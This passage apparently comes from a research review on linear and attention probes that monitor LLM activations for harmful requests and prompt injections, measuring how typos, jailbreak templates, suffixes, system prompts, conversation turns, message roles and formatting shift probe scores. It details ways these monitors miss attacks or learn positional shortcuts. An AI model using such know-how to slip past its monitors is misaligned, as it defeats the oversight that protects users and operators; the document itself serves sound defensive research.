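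The weights in each of the model's attention heads sum to 1, as they do in an attention probe, so a longer prompt spreads them over more tokens. But the model has far more heads than a probe, and its training has shaped which tokens they attend to. No simple formula gives a request's share of the final activation, so the effect of length on a single-token probe has to be measured.

### Whether the activation reveals the prompt's length

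A probe can use prompt length as a shortcut only if the activation encodes length. The design of most open models seems to make this harder, because they use rotary position embeddings, which make the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them and not on their absolute positions. In principle, a token should have the same activation at position 50 as at position 100, apart from the effect of its context.

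In practice, the model still gets some information about absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace this information to two sources. One is the sum in the formula above, which has i + 1 terms and so changes with position. The other is the first token, which can attend only to itself, so its activation doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt and later tokens can use it as a fixed reference.

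The leak is strongest at the start of a text. On Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, it fell about fourfold between the first five tokens and the next seven, halved by token 25, and was small after that. One reason is that each extra term changes a long sum less than a short one. Such a leak would hardly help a probe tell 200 tokens from 2,000. But Ruscio and colleagues measured attention scores, and position could be easier to recover from the activations.

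Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, found individual activation coordinates that rise or fall steadily across 1,000 tokens in most layers of several models. They attribute these mainly to the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Give it Space!* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. In an encoder model with rotary embeddings and no causal mask, a linear readout recovered only 6% to 32% of the variance in token position, depending on the layer.

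Yu and colleagues found the steady trend by averaging over 2,000 random strings and smoothing over 100 tokens. A probe reads a single prompt, where differences in content could easily hide the trend.

Evidence on the length of replies is stronger. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that attention outputs in the second layer correlate strongly with the number of tokens generated so far. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) could estimate a reply's length from its last token as early as layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B. *How Much is Left?* (2026) recovers the number of tokens still to come with a linear probe. Information about reply length is more useful to a model than information about prompt length, because the model has to end its reply at some point.

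The closest test of prompt length is in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026). The probe uses the activation at the last prompt token of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether the model's code will pass its tests. On 444 programming tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for the number of prompt tokens alone. When Di Cicco subtracted a linear fit on prompt length from each of the activation's 2,560 coordinates, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.842.

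The part of the activation that varied with length therefore carried some of the signal, but far from most of it. Subtracting that part may remove more than the effect of length. If longer tasks are harder, it also removes information about difficulty.

None of these studies tries to recover a chat prompt's token count from the marker that closes the user's turn, and none involves harmful requests. The activation at that marker probably encodes the prompt's length roughly, but nobody has shown how precisely, or whether this information lies along a harmfulness probe's weight vector.

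### Two reading places, four tokens apart

Fomin trained probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the first and last of the five template tokens, then tested them on datasets left out of training. The user's text is the same for both positions, and the tokens between them never change. The table gives the share of prompts classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset left out | Content | Marker closing the user's turn | Final template token |
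|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% | 65.0% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly jailbreaks | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% | 29.1% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool outputs | 98.9% | 94.9% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| All 17, weighted by size | | 81.8% | 78.9% |

The closing marker has the better weighted average, but the final token did better on 11 of the 17 datasets and worse on only five. The closing marker leads on average because of LLMail, which supplies almost 10,000 of the 105,000 prompts. Without LLMail, the final token would lead by about 1.2 points.

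The results also differ by type of attack. The final token did better on harmful requests and WildJailbreak's jailbreaks, including four layers earlier. It did worse on LLMail and InjecAgent, and the gap was wider four layers earlier (84.0% against 24.1% on LLMail). One possible explanation, which Fomin does not test, is that the final token holds more information about the model's upcoming reply. That information would include signs that the model is going to refuse a harmful request, but there would be no such signs if the model had not detected an injected instruction.

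On this evidence, the final token looks like the better choice for a probe meant only for harmful requests. It also did slightly better on most of the harmless datasets, so its gain did not come simply from flagging more prompts of every kind. But the two datasets of plain harmful requests contain just 920 prompts, and these results come from one model.

### A few mistyped characters

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) kept the reading position fixed and changed the text in front of it. They took 100 ordinary prompts of 100 to 300 words, replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and measured the angle between the activations before and after. At the mistyped token, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the layer and which of three models they used, while its length hardly changed.

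If an activation vector of length R turns by an angle θ, its tip moves 2R sin(θ/2), and the probe's score changes by at most that distance times the length of the probe's weight vector w. A turn of 50 degrees moves the tip by 0.85R, and a turn of 5 degrees moves it by 0.09R.

The disturbance from a typo falls below 15% of its original size within about 10 tokens, so how much reaches the closing marker depends on how near the end the typo is. On Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens back turned the activation at the marker by 4.7 degrees. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop turned it by 7.9 degrees, and replacing the question mark with a slash turned it by 26.4. The activations for two entirely different prompts are on average 34.6 degrees apart at the marker.

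In a short message, every typo is near the end. Misspelling "France" in "What is the capital of Crance?" rotates the activation at the marker by 44.2 degrees, more than the typical difference between two unrelated prompts, even though the model still answers Paris.

To measure how this affects detection, David and colleagues trained a linear probe on 29 datasets and tested it on prompts with an average of 3.3 character edits, most of them near the end. The probe detects malicious input in general. Plain harmful requests make up only 920 of its roughly 54,600 malicious examples, and most of the rest are prompt injections, so the figures may not carry over exactly to a harmfulness probe.

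| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Detection at 5% false alarms | 99.5% | 96.7% |

After the edits, the miss rate at 1% false alarms rose from 2.6% to 14.6%, while AUROC fell by only 0.55 points. The edits affected prompts very unevenly. The median score of malicious prompts did not change, but the scores of about 5% of them fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. AUROC is computed over all pairs of malicious and benign prompts, so a small group of large drops barely changes it, but each of those drops can be a miss at a strict threshold. Recalibration doesn't recover the loss, because the 14.6% miss rate was already measured at a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on edited text.

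The edits rarely changed what the prompt meant. David and colleagues had a language model compare replies to the original and edited prompts, and in 94.6% of pairs it judged that the replying model had interpreted both prompts as the same request. That figure also covers prompts changed by a much heavier kind of editing, described next.

### Local and scattered edits

Damage confined to a few tokens should barely affect a probe that uses many tokens. David and colleagues tested this with five probes. They also tested the opposite case, a typo in every second word, as a stress test rather than a model of how people type. The table shows the percentage-point change in detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

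| Probe | Edits near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Single token, linear | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Mean of all tokens, after a small neural network | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Any kind of pooling nearly removed the loss from edits near the end of the prompt. David and colleagues also tried a more flexible classifier, a small neural network, on the same single token, but it still lost 12.5 points, so the weakness lies in where the probe reads.

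Scattered typos reverse part of the ranking. A probe that averages equally over the whole message includes every damaged token, and it lost more than twice as much as the single-token probe. Attention and MultiMax probes can give more weight to the tokens that still carry a clear signal, and they lost the least. The 0.1-point gap between those two is too small to rank them, because results vary between training runs.

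### Reading after a fixed suffix

The disturbance fades within about 10 tokens, so a probe can avoid most of it by reading at a later token. The user's message has no later tokens, so David and colleagues append a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens and apply the probe at its end. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a cache, which later tokens use for attention. The monitor adds the suffix to a temporary branch of this cache and discards the branch after applying the probe. The model then writes its reply from the original cache, so the suffix doesn't affect it.

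This requires retraining the probe at the new position but adds little computation. For a single request, the suffix added less than 4 milliseconds on prompts of up to about 1,500 tokens. For 32 requests at once, it added 71 to 135 milliseconds. The suffix works better as a separate system message than as part of the user's message, where about twice as much of the disturbance remains.

David and colleagues compared the suffix with a more familiar remedy, training the original probe on text with random edits.

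| | Detection, unedited | Detection, edited | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| Trained on edited text | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 points |
| Fixed suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 points |

Training on edited text makes the probe robust to the edits its developer thought of. Using the suffix doesn't require the developer to anticipate edits, which may be why it did better.

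These results all used test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. On datasets left out of training, the suffix raised detection of unedited prompts from 38.9% to 47.2%, again at 1% false alarms, but edits lowered detection by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 without it. Detection on some of these datasets was already so low that edits could lower it only slightly, so the comparison doesn't prove that the suffix fails there. But the near-complete repair remains unconfirmed on unfamiliar prompts.

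The suffix also does not remove the influence of prompt length. It makes the last 30 tokens the same in every prompt, but those tokens still attend to everything before them. David and colleagues did not vary length to test whether the suffix makes the score steadier.

### What the suffix should say

David and Fomin kept this method and varied the wording. They compared suffixes of similar length on nine datasets containing malicious prompts. They left each dataset out of training in turn and ranked its malicious prompts against one shared pool of harmless ones. One suffix stated an unrelated fact about the ocean. Another asked the model to read the message carefully. Two asked it to classify the input, one as malicious or benign and the other with the meaningless labels A and B.

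| Suffix | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Gemma | Detection at 1% false alarms, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 | not reported |
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 |

(All figures are changes in points from having no suffix.)

On Llama, asking for a classification improved the ranking even when the labels were meaningless, while the unrelated fact did not help. David and Fomin conclude that, at least for AUROC, the format of the request matters and the named criterion does not. One of their results complicates this, because a suffix that asked for classification by length, an arbitrary criterion, lowered Llama's AUROC by 1.6 points, although it raised Gemma's by 3.1.

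At a strict threshold, average detection on Llama rose from 31% to 51% with the malicious and benign labels, but fell to 22% with A and B. On HarmBench, the A and B labels raised AUROC from 80.9% to 90.0% but lowered detection at 1% false alarms from 24.2% to 4.5%. An operator who chose a suffix by AUROC alone could therefore miss more harmful requests than before.

The averages in the "read carefully" row also hide large differences between datasets. On Llama, that suffix lowered AUROC by 19 points on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password. On the other eight datasets it raised AUROC by an average of 1.9 points, about half the gain from A and B. On HarmBench it raised AUROC by 7.5 points, compared with 10.2 for the malicious and benign labels. For plain harmful requests, much of the improvement may therefore come from changing where the probe reads and prompting the model to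 pay attention, without asking it to classify the request.

The result is weaker on Qwen. A classification suffix added at most about one point, and it beat the "read carefully" suffix on only four of the nine datasets. Qwen had less room to improve because its average AUROC was already 94% without a suffix, compared with 90% for Llama. David and Fomin also ran Qwen in its thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, and they do not separate the effect of this mode from that of the higher baseline.

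It is still unclear why the suffix works. On Gemma, the direction that separates malicious from harmless prompts differs between datasets, and adding any suffix makes these directions more similar. A direction computed from the other datasets then separated a new dataset's malicious prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, up from 0.74. But this greater similarity can't be the whole explanation, because on Llama the same test gave 0.93 before any suffix and hardly changed with one, yet the suffix improved Llama's probe slightly more than Gemma's.

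### Harmful requests inside longer text

Typos change a single-token probe's score without changing what the user wants. Jailbreak templates also leave the request intact, but they add a lot of text. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) measured how this affects probes that read the final prompt token. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a system that uses a probe to decide whether to activate a separate refusal component, and were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda tested them on the same harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates, and on harmless XSTest prompts.

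| Model | Plain requests missed | Wrapped requests missed | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 5.0% | 36.4% | 36.0% |

On Llama, wrapping requests raised the miss rate from 5% to about 28%. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but the probes already flag 23% to 36% of XSTest's harmless questions.

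Making the probe larger did not reliably improve detection. These probes first reduce the activation to 64 numbers. Increasing that to 1,024 raised detection of wrapped requests on Llama from 72.2% to 78.0% but lowered it on OLMo3 from 63.6% to 55.7%. Doda also looked at the direction from the average harmless training prompt to the average missed jailbreak. On Llama, only 3.5% of its squared length lies in the part of the activation that the probe can use, compared with about 1.6% for a random direction. The probe can therefore use very little of the difference between these jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

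Doda then applied the same probes to every token of the missed prompts. In 279 of the 696 misses across the three models, Doda could find the original request word for word inside the template. Each of these requests contained at least one token that the probe scored as harmful. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the final token averaged 0.174. Doda concludes that evidence of harm is visible earlier in the prompt but no longer at the end.

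That conclusion needs a control. The highest score anywhere in a harmless XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998 on Llama, and a probe that took the maximum over all tokens flagged every XSTest prompt on all three models. Doda trained the probes only on final tokens, so their scores on other tokens may mean little. A high score inside a harmful request would be informative if harmless sentences of the same length, in the same templates, scored lower, but Doda doesn't report that comparison.

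A second method gives better evidence that the earlier tokens contain something useful. Doda fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, one to the activations of plain harmful prompts and one to those of harmless prompts. For a message of T tokens with activations z₁ to z_T, reduced to 64 dimensions, the score is

s = (1/T) [log p_harm(z₁…z_T) − log p_benign(z₁…z_T)]

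This score detected 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts, with no jailbreaks in its training data.

It is unclear how much of the original drop comes from length, because a template adds both length and adversarial content. On the same prompts, the miss rate ranges from 13% on Mistral to 36% on OLMo3. Extra length alone therefore doesn't cause a fixed loss, though some models may be more sensitive to it than others. Doda argues that the probes don't fail on unfamiliar data in general, since they detect at least 96% of AdvBench and HarmBench requests. But those requests are also plain, so they don't test the probes on unfamiliar lengths.

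The rapid fading of typos doesn't settle the question either. A typo may fade because the error stops mattering once the model recovers the intended word, whereas a request remains relevant to the reply however much text follows it. In Fomin's comparison, a probe whose training data included other jailbreaks detected more of WildJailbreak than of HarmBench, which contains plain requests. This suggests that unfamiliar content is an important cause, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

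Doda reports correlations with length for the hidden Markov score, but not for the final-token probe. Dividing by T did not remove the association. Among harmless XSTest prompts, longer ones tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48. Since the wrapped requests are long and XSTest's questions are short, length could account for some of the separation between them. Doda leaves length-controlled jailbreaks to future work, and the test set has no long harmless prompts to show how often the score flags a prompt just for being long.

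## System prompts, turns and message roles

Typos and jailbreak templates change the text of the request, but the rest of the conversation can also change a probe's score. A developer may put a system prompt ahead of the request, the request may come in the tenth message instead of the first, or it may arrive in a tool message, which gives the model the output of a program such as a web search.

Datasets often change several of the three factors (system prompt, turn and message role) at once. Adding a system prompt moves the request further from the start of the text. Moving the request to a later turn puts earlier user messages and model replies before it. A tool message normally follows at least one user message and one tool call by the model. Measuring the effect of one factor requires holding the other two fixed, which few experiments do.

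### The Mosscap system prompt

Every sample in Mosscap, the password-extraction dataset, is malicious. In Fomin's benchmark, they all have the same system prompt, which gives the assistant a password it must not reveal. When the training data included Mosscap, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 99.5% of held-out Mosscap samples. When Fomin left Mosscap out of training, accuracy fell to 79.4%. Because the dataset has no harmless samples, every error is a missed malicious sample, so the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6%.

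A system-prompt shortcut would produce this pattern. The password prompt appears only in malicious samples, so a probe that responds to its trace in the activation classifies every Mosscap sample correctly, regardless of the user's message. Without Mosscap in the training data, that response doesn't help the probe classify the training samples. Of the 14 autoencoder features that Fomin identified as shortcuts, six depended on Mosscap, more than on any other dataset.

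But the probe may not have used the system prompt. Leaving out Mosscap also removes the only dataset devoted to password extraction, so the probe may have done worse because the attack was unfamiliar. Accuracy on jayavibhav, a mix of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, fell by 25.4 points in the same comparison, and Fomin describes no shared system prompt in that dataset. The two Mosscap figures also come from different samples, one of 27,728 examples from the official test split and one of 10,114 from the benchmark.

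If there is a shortcut, it probably depends on the wording of this system prompt, not on the presence of one. Fomin describes system messages in two other datasets, BIPIA and InjecAgent, and about 96% of their 16,054 samples are malicious. Both datasets stayed in training when Mosscap was left out, so a probe that had learned to treat any system prompt as a sign of an attack could have kept using that rule, and it would have caught Mosscap.

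The size of the drop also depends on the model. On Llama-3.3-70B, a final-layer probe that wasn't trained on Mosscap still detected 94.6% of it, so the drop there can't exceed 5.4 points.

A direct test would remove the system prompt from Mosscap's attacks and attach it to harmless messages. A probe that relied on the prompt would miss more of the attacks and flag more of the harmless messages. The false alarms could be the more serious error in practice, because a company that deploys a password-guarding assistant sends the same system prompt with every conversation, and most of its users are not attackers.

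### Adding a safety prompt to the same request

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, ran an early controlled experiment of this kind on safety prompts, which are instructions placed before the query that tell the model to avoid harmful content. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate pairs of harmful and harmless questions that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a bridge, and kept 100 of each after filtering. The two groups averaged 14.0 and 13.8 tokens, so length could hardly separate them. They gave each question to eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters, both without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts.

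Zheng and colleagues plotted the final layer's activation at the last input token along the directions of greatest variance. Harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt. Adding safety prompts moved both kinds of question in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refuses, but did not noticeably increase the separation. Llama-2-chat refused 4% of the harmless questions without a safety prompt and 10% to 21% with one. The increase was much smaller on some models, such as one version of Mistral, which went from 0% to at most 2%.

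If a system prompt moves every activation by the same δ, every score shifts by w·δ and only the threshold is wrong. The content-only probe from the earlier worked example has an AUROC of 0.92 and a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts. A system prompt that raises every score by half a standard deviation increases false alarms to 3.4% and detection from 37% to 57%. Lowering every score by the same amount cuts detection to 20%.

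Recalibrating the threshold on traffic with the new system prompt would completely correct a shift of this kind, because the two classes remain equally far apart. An operator whose customers write their own system prompts would need a separate threshold for each prompt or have to accept some drift.

Zheng and colleagues measured activations and refusals but not the errors of a deployed probe, so the size of w·δ for a harmfulness probe is unknown. Safety prompts are also a special case because they are meant to make refusal more likely. A system prompt about tone or output format may not have that effect.

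The token at which a probe reads activations may also matter. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) builds on Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the marker that closes the turn cluster by whether the model refuses. If this holds generally, a safety prompt should disturb a probe at the closing marker more than one at the instruction's last token.

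Later work usually keeps the system prompt constant, so it gives little evidence about the effect of changing it. Kale and Vishwanath used one system prompt in all their runs, because their data-collection software names four but defines only one. Husieva and Alvarez gave two of their models a long safety prompt and the third, Gemma-2-9B, none, because Gemma's template has no system role. A difference between Gemma and the other two could therefore come from the model or from the prompt. David and colleagues added a system message after the request and retrained the probe to read there, so their results don't show how an existing probe responds to a new system prompt.

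### Position in an agent's conversation

The best evidence on turns comes from prompt-injection probes, not harmfulness probes. Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model carries out tasks in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. In each run, the model makes a series of tool calls, and an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or email that it reads.

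Their probes produce a score at each point just before the model acts. A point is labelled positive if the tool output the model has just read contains injected text, whether or not the model then obeys it. In the usual set-up, the negative examples are other points in the same attacked runs, before or after the injection arrives, when the model has just read an ordinary tool output. These negatives also come at different steps and follow different amounts of text than the positives, so a probe can separate the classes partly by learning when injections tend to arrive.

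Kale and Vishwanath's no-model baseline measures how much such information is worth. It extends a check that Li, Fan and Zhuang had applied to a single web agent, and its seven inputs are:

- for position, the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output
- for length, the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output and all tool outputs together

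On the usual test, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that the training data covered and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The four position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86. The length numbers accounted for the rest of the baseline's performance, because an injection makes the tool output longer.

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attacked prompt with the prompt from the same point in a run of the same task without the injection. In one banking task, the user asks the model to pay a bill. The model opens the bill in both runs, but only one copy contains the attacker's paragraph. To check that the prompts in each pair otherwise matched, they replayed the clean runs' tool calls with the injection inserted, using four models and a quarter of the tasks. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the resulting prompt matched the attacked one token for token.

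The baseline's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when attacks were compared with their clean twins. An attack and its twin occur at the same step, so the baseline can't use position to tell them apart. Its remaining performance above chance comes from the extra length of the injected text.

The probes themselves also did worse against twins. The table gives results for applications covered in training, with the usual training data.

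| Model | AUROC, usual test | AUROC against twins | Twins flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Attacks detected at 5% of twins flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.94 | 70% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.80 | 87% | 7% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 77% | 36% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.99 | 0.87 | 82% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.99 | 0.95 | 67% | 90% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 89% | 69% |

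All six probes look nearly perfect on the usual test, but at the default threshold they flagged a median 80% of clean twins, which contain no injection. In new applications, the median was 70%.

The probes do detect part of the injection, since their median AUROC against clean twins was 0.87, and 0.90 in new applications. Length may account for some of this, but the length-only baseline reached an AUROC of at most 0.75. A typical probe therefore scores the clean twin above the threshold because of its position in the conversation, and scores the attack higher still because of the injected text.

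"The moment" includes more than the step number. In both runs the model has also just opened the kind of document in which AgentDojo plants injections, and a probe may have learned to associate that kind of document with attacks. The results also depend on the classifier. A logistic regression trained on the same data with a stronger penalty on large weights flagged a median 59% of twins and had an AUROC of 0.92 against them.

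Kale and Vishwanath caution that these cues come from how AgentDojo is built. Its injections arrive at predictable moments and usually add text, and real traffic may not share either property. The 80% figure comes from twins, the harmless cases that most resemble attacks, so it does not estimate false alarms on ordinary traffic. The same probes flagged 18% to 35% of all normal tool outputs in clean runs, depending on the model, which is still far too many for the low false-alarm rates that monitors need.

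A harmfulness probe would learn the same shortcut if its harmful training examples tended to come at later turns than its harmless ones. This could easily happen if a developer combined multi-turn jailbreaks with single harmless questions. Kramár and colleagues reduced the risk by training on both multi-turn attacks and harmless multi-turn conversations chosen to be hard to tell apart from attacks. They still list multi-turn data among the shifts that their work does not fully address. They set their thresholds on validation data that contained no multi-turn conversations, so the thresholds would not correct for a general shift in scores between single messages and long chats.

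### Requests that become harmful over several turns

In a chat, a user may build up to a harmful request through messages that each look harmless. The earlier turns are then part of what makes the last one harmful, so researchers cannot always treat turn position as a nuisance variable.

Husieva and Alvarez studied such conversations on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They generated the harmful ones with three automated methods for multi-turn jailbreaks and compared them with harmless dialogues. They used the average activation of harmful prompts minus that of harmless prompts as the weight vector w, instead of training a probe.

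The resulting scores separated harmful from harmless conversations poorly in early turns and better in middle and late ones. This pattern was clearest for two of the three methods. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may state the harmful purpose more openly, in which case the improvement would come from their content rather than the turn number. The label depends on the goal of the whole conversation, and an opening message may contain nothing to detect, so a low AUROC in the early turns is not necessarily an error.

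To separate these influences, they gave the model the conversation in four forms:

- the full conversation up to the current turn
- the latest message alone
- the original harmful request after harmless filler turns that match a real attack in number and length
- the whole conversation joined into one user message

Removing the history generally lowered the AUROC, so a monitor that reads only the newest message would lose useful evidence. Joining the turns into one message also generally lowered it, even though the words stayed the same. The boundaries between turns may help the model represent harm. But joining the turns also moves the model's replies into the user's message, so this comparison changes the roles as well as removing the boundaries.

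In an earlier study, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that joined and original conversations produced similar activations. But they looked at the model's reply instead of the user's message, and used only five handwritten attacks on one model.

Husieva and Alvarez computed one weight vector from single requests, another from the same requests after filler turns, and a third from the final turns of the generated conversations. The third gave the highest AUROC, which stayed high across layers, while the first two varied more and did worse in early layers. Since the second and third match in number of turns, the third's advantage probably comes from the content of the conversations rather than their length.

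The third vector may partly capture the writing style of the jailbreak methods. Vectors usually worked best on the method that produced them and transferred unevenly to the others. The analysis also reports only AUROC, which cannot show whether scores drift past a fixed threshold as a harmless chat gets longer.

### How models represent roles

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how closely a model's activations follow the role labels in the chat template. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each passage in every role's markup in turn, and trained a linear classifier to estimate the probability of each role from a single token's activation. The same passages appear in every role, so the classifier can learn only the effects of the markup.

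They then applied the classifier to 200 real conversations on each of four models. When the users' messages were relabelled as tool output, the classifier still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, and it never gave the tool role more than 20%. How a message was written affected its apparent role much more than its label did.

A case study on gpt-oss-20b found a similar result for the model's own reasoning. The average probability of the reasoning role was 85% when the reasoning text had the correct markup, 83% when it had no markup and 85% when it was inside a user message.

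This suggests that moving a request unchanged from a user message to a tool message may alter the activation less than expected. A harmfulness probe's score could still change, because the role classifier responds only to differences that distinguish roles, and the markup could move the activation along the probe's weight vector.

It also suggests that harmless tool output that reads like a command might raise a probe's score. Kale and Vishwanath tested this by replacing injections with harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Their probes flagged a median 90% of these, but they also flagged 80% of the clean twins at the same moments, so the instruction itself can explain only a small part of the false alarms. The increase over the twins ranged from 5 to 23 percentage points across individual models.

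For the system role, position mattered more than wording or markup. In a test on gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues removed all markup from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly labelled system prompt at token 100. The classifier gave that prompt only about a 5% probability of being in the system role, but gave unlabelled text at the very start close to 100%. When a system prompt was at the start, the classifier's probability for the system role still fell with each further token.

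On this model, adding a system prompt supplies new text and may also push the user's request out of the early positions that the model treats as system text. This makes the presence of a system prompt hard to separate from the position of the request. Ye and colleagues expect the effect of position to vary between models and did not test others.

### Tests of the message role

Kale and Vishwanath count text as a prompt injection when it appears in a tool output and asks for something the user did not request. The same text in the user's own message would be a legitimate instruction, so role is part of what an injection probe has to detect. For a harmfulness probe, role is a nuisance variable. Results about role are therefore harder to carry over between the two tasks than results about position.

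Fomin's broader detector gave very different results on two models when attacks appeared in an unfamiliar role. InjecAgent places its attacks in tool messages, after a system message, a harmless user request and a tool call. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe detected 98.9% of its attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. The 98.9% does not establish that the probe can distinguish attacks from harmless tool messages, because InjecAgent contains no harmless samples and a probe that flagged every tool message would score 100%.

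Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, removed role and turn as possible cues. They put the user's task and the external content into two labelled fields of a single user message, with the same one-line system prompt every time. For each of two models, they compared 2,000 injections with 1,000 harmless examples in this layout. Any difference in scores must therefore come from the content, including its wording and length.

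One of their probes was trained on AgentDojo with nearly the same recipe as Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe. Its AUROC was 0.836 on Qwen3.6-35B and 0.683 on Gemma-4-26B, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for Kale and Vishwanath's probes on AgentDojo's usual test. A drop like this would be expected if much of the original score came from position. But the new test also moved the external content from a tool message to a user message and used different models and attacks, including some attacks selected because they had succeeded against the model, so the results don't show how much of the drop comes from the layout.

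A second probe, trained on pairs of clean and injected prompts and read at the final token, scored 0.793 on Qwen and 0.935 on Gemma. Which of the two probes scores higher therefore depends on the model, and neither training method is clearly better once the layout is fixed.

Gupta and Tembey also adapted the role classifier to measure how much the external text looked like system text. This measure alone separated injections from harmless content with an AUROC of 0.707 on Qwen and 0.770 on Gemma, although the markup was identical in every example. The part of the activation that reflects role therefore also carries information about what the text says. Deleting that part to make an injection probe insensitive to markup would probably also remove some evidence of injection.

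## Markdown, code blocks and other formatting

Role markup comes from the chat template, but users and programs also add their own. People write lists and code in markdown, which formats plain text with punctuation. Programs often pass text to a model as JSON, which stores it in quoted, named fields. A harmfulness probe should give a request about the same score in any of these formats, but the direct evidence on format is more limited than the evidence on length.

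### One request in four formats

The following harmless request is about stopping a computer program. In plain text:

    Find the Python process on port 8000, kill it, and check that the port is free.

As a markdown list:

    - Find the Python process on port 8000
    - Kill it
    - Check that the port is free

As a fenced code block:

    ```
    Find the Python process on port 8000, kill it, and check that the port is free.
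    ```

As JSON:

    {"request": "Find the Python process on port 8000, kill it, and check that the port is free."}

| Format | Characters | Characters before the first word | Last character | Changes to the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 79 | 0 | Full stop | None |
| Markdown list | 78 | 2 | The letter e | Drops "and", capitalises "Kill" and "Check" |
| Fenced code block | 87 | 4 | Backtick | None |
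| JSON | 94 | 13 | Closing brace | Adds the field name "request" |

(Line breaks count as characters.)

The list is almost exactly as long as the plain sentence, but it changes the tokens most. Tokenisers usually assign different tokens to "kill" after a space and "Kill" after a list marker, so the list alters the word a harmfulness probe is most likely to respond to. The code block and the JSON keep the sentence intact and add tokens around it. A longer request would also change inside the JSON, because quotation marks and line breaks within a field need backslashes.

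An opening code fence or brace can change the activation of every word in the request. Later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so a closing fence or brace leaves those words' activations unchanged, but it does change the text just before the end of the user's turn, where many single-token probes read. David and colleagues found that changing only the final punctuation mark can shift the activation there considerably. A closing backtick or brace might do the same, but they didn't test markdown or code.

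For a mean probe, suppose that the request has n tokens with an average score of m, and that formatting adds k tokens with an average score of c. If the scores of the original tokens stay the same, the prompt's score changes by

k(c − m) / (n + k)

Adding six tokens shifts the score of a 20-token request by 23% of the difference between c and m, but shifts the score of a 2,000-token request by only 0.3% of that difference. A single code fence therefore matters mainly in short messages. Markup that recurs throughout a document, such as table borders or field names, contributes the same share of the average regardless of the document's length.

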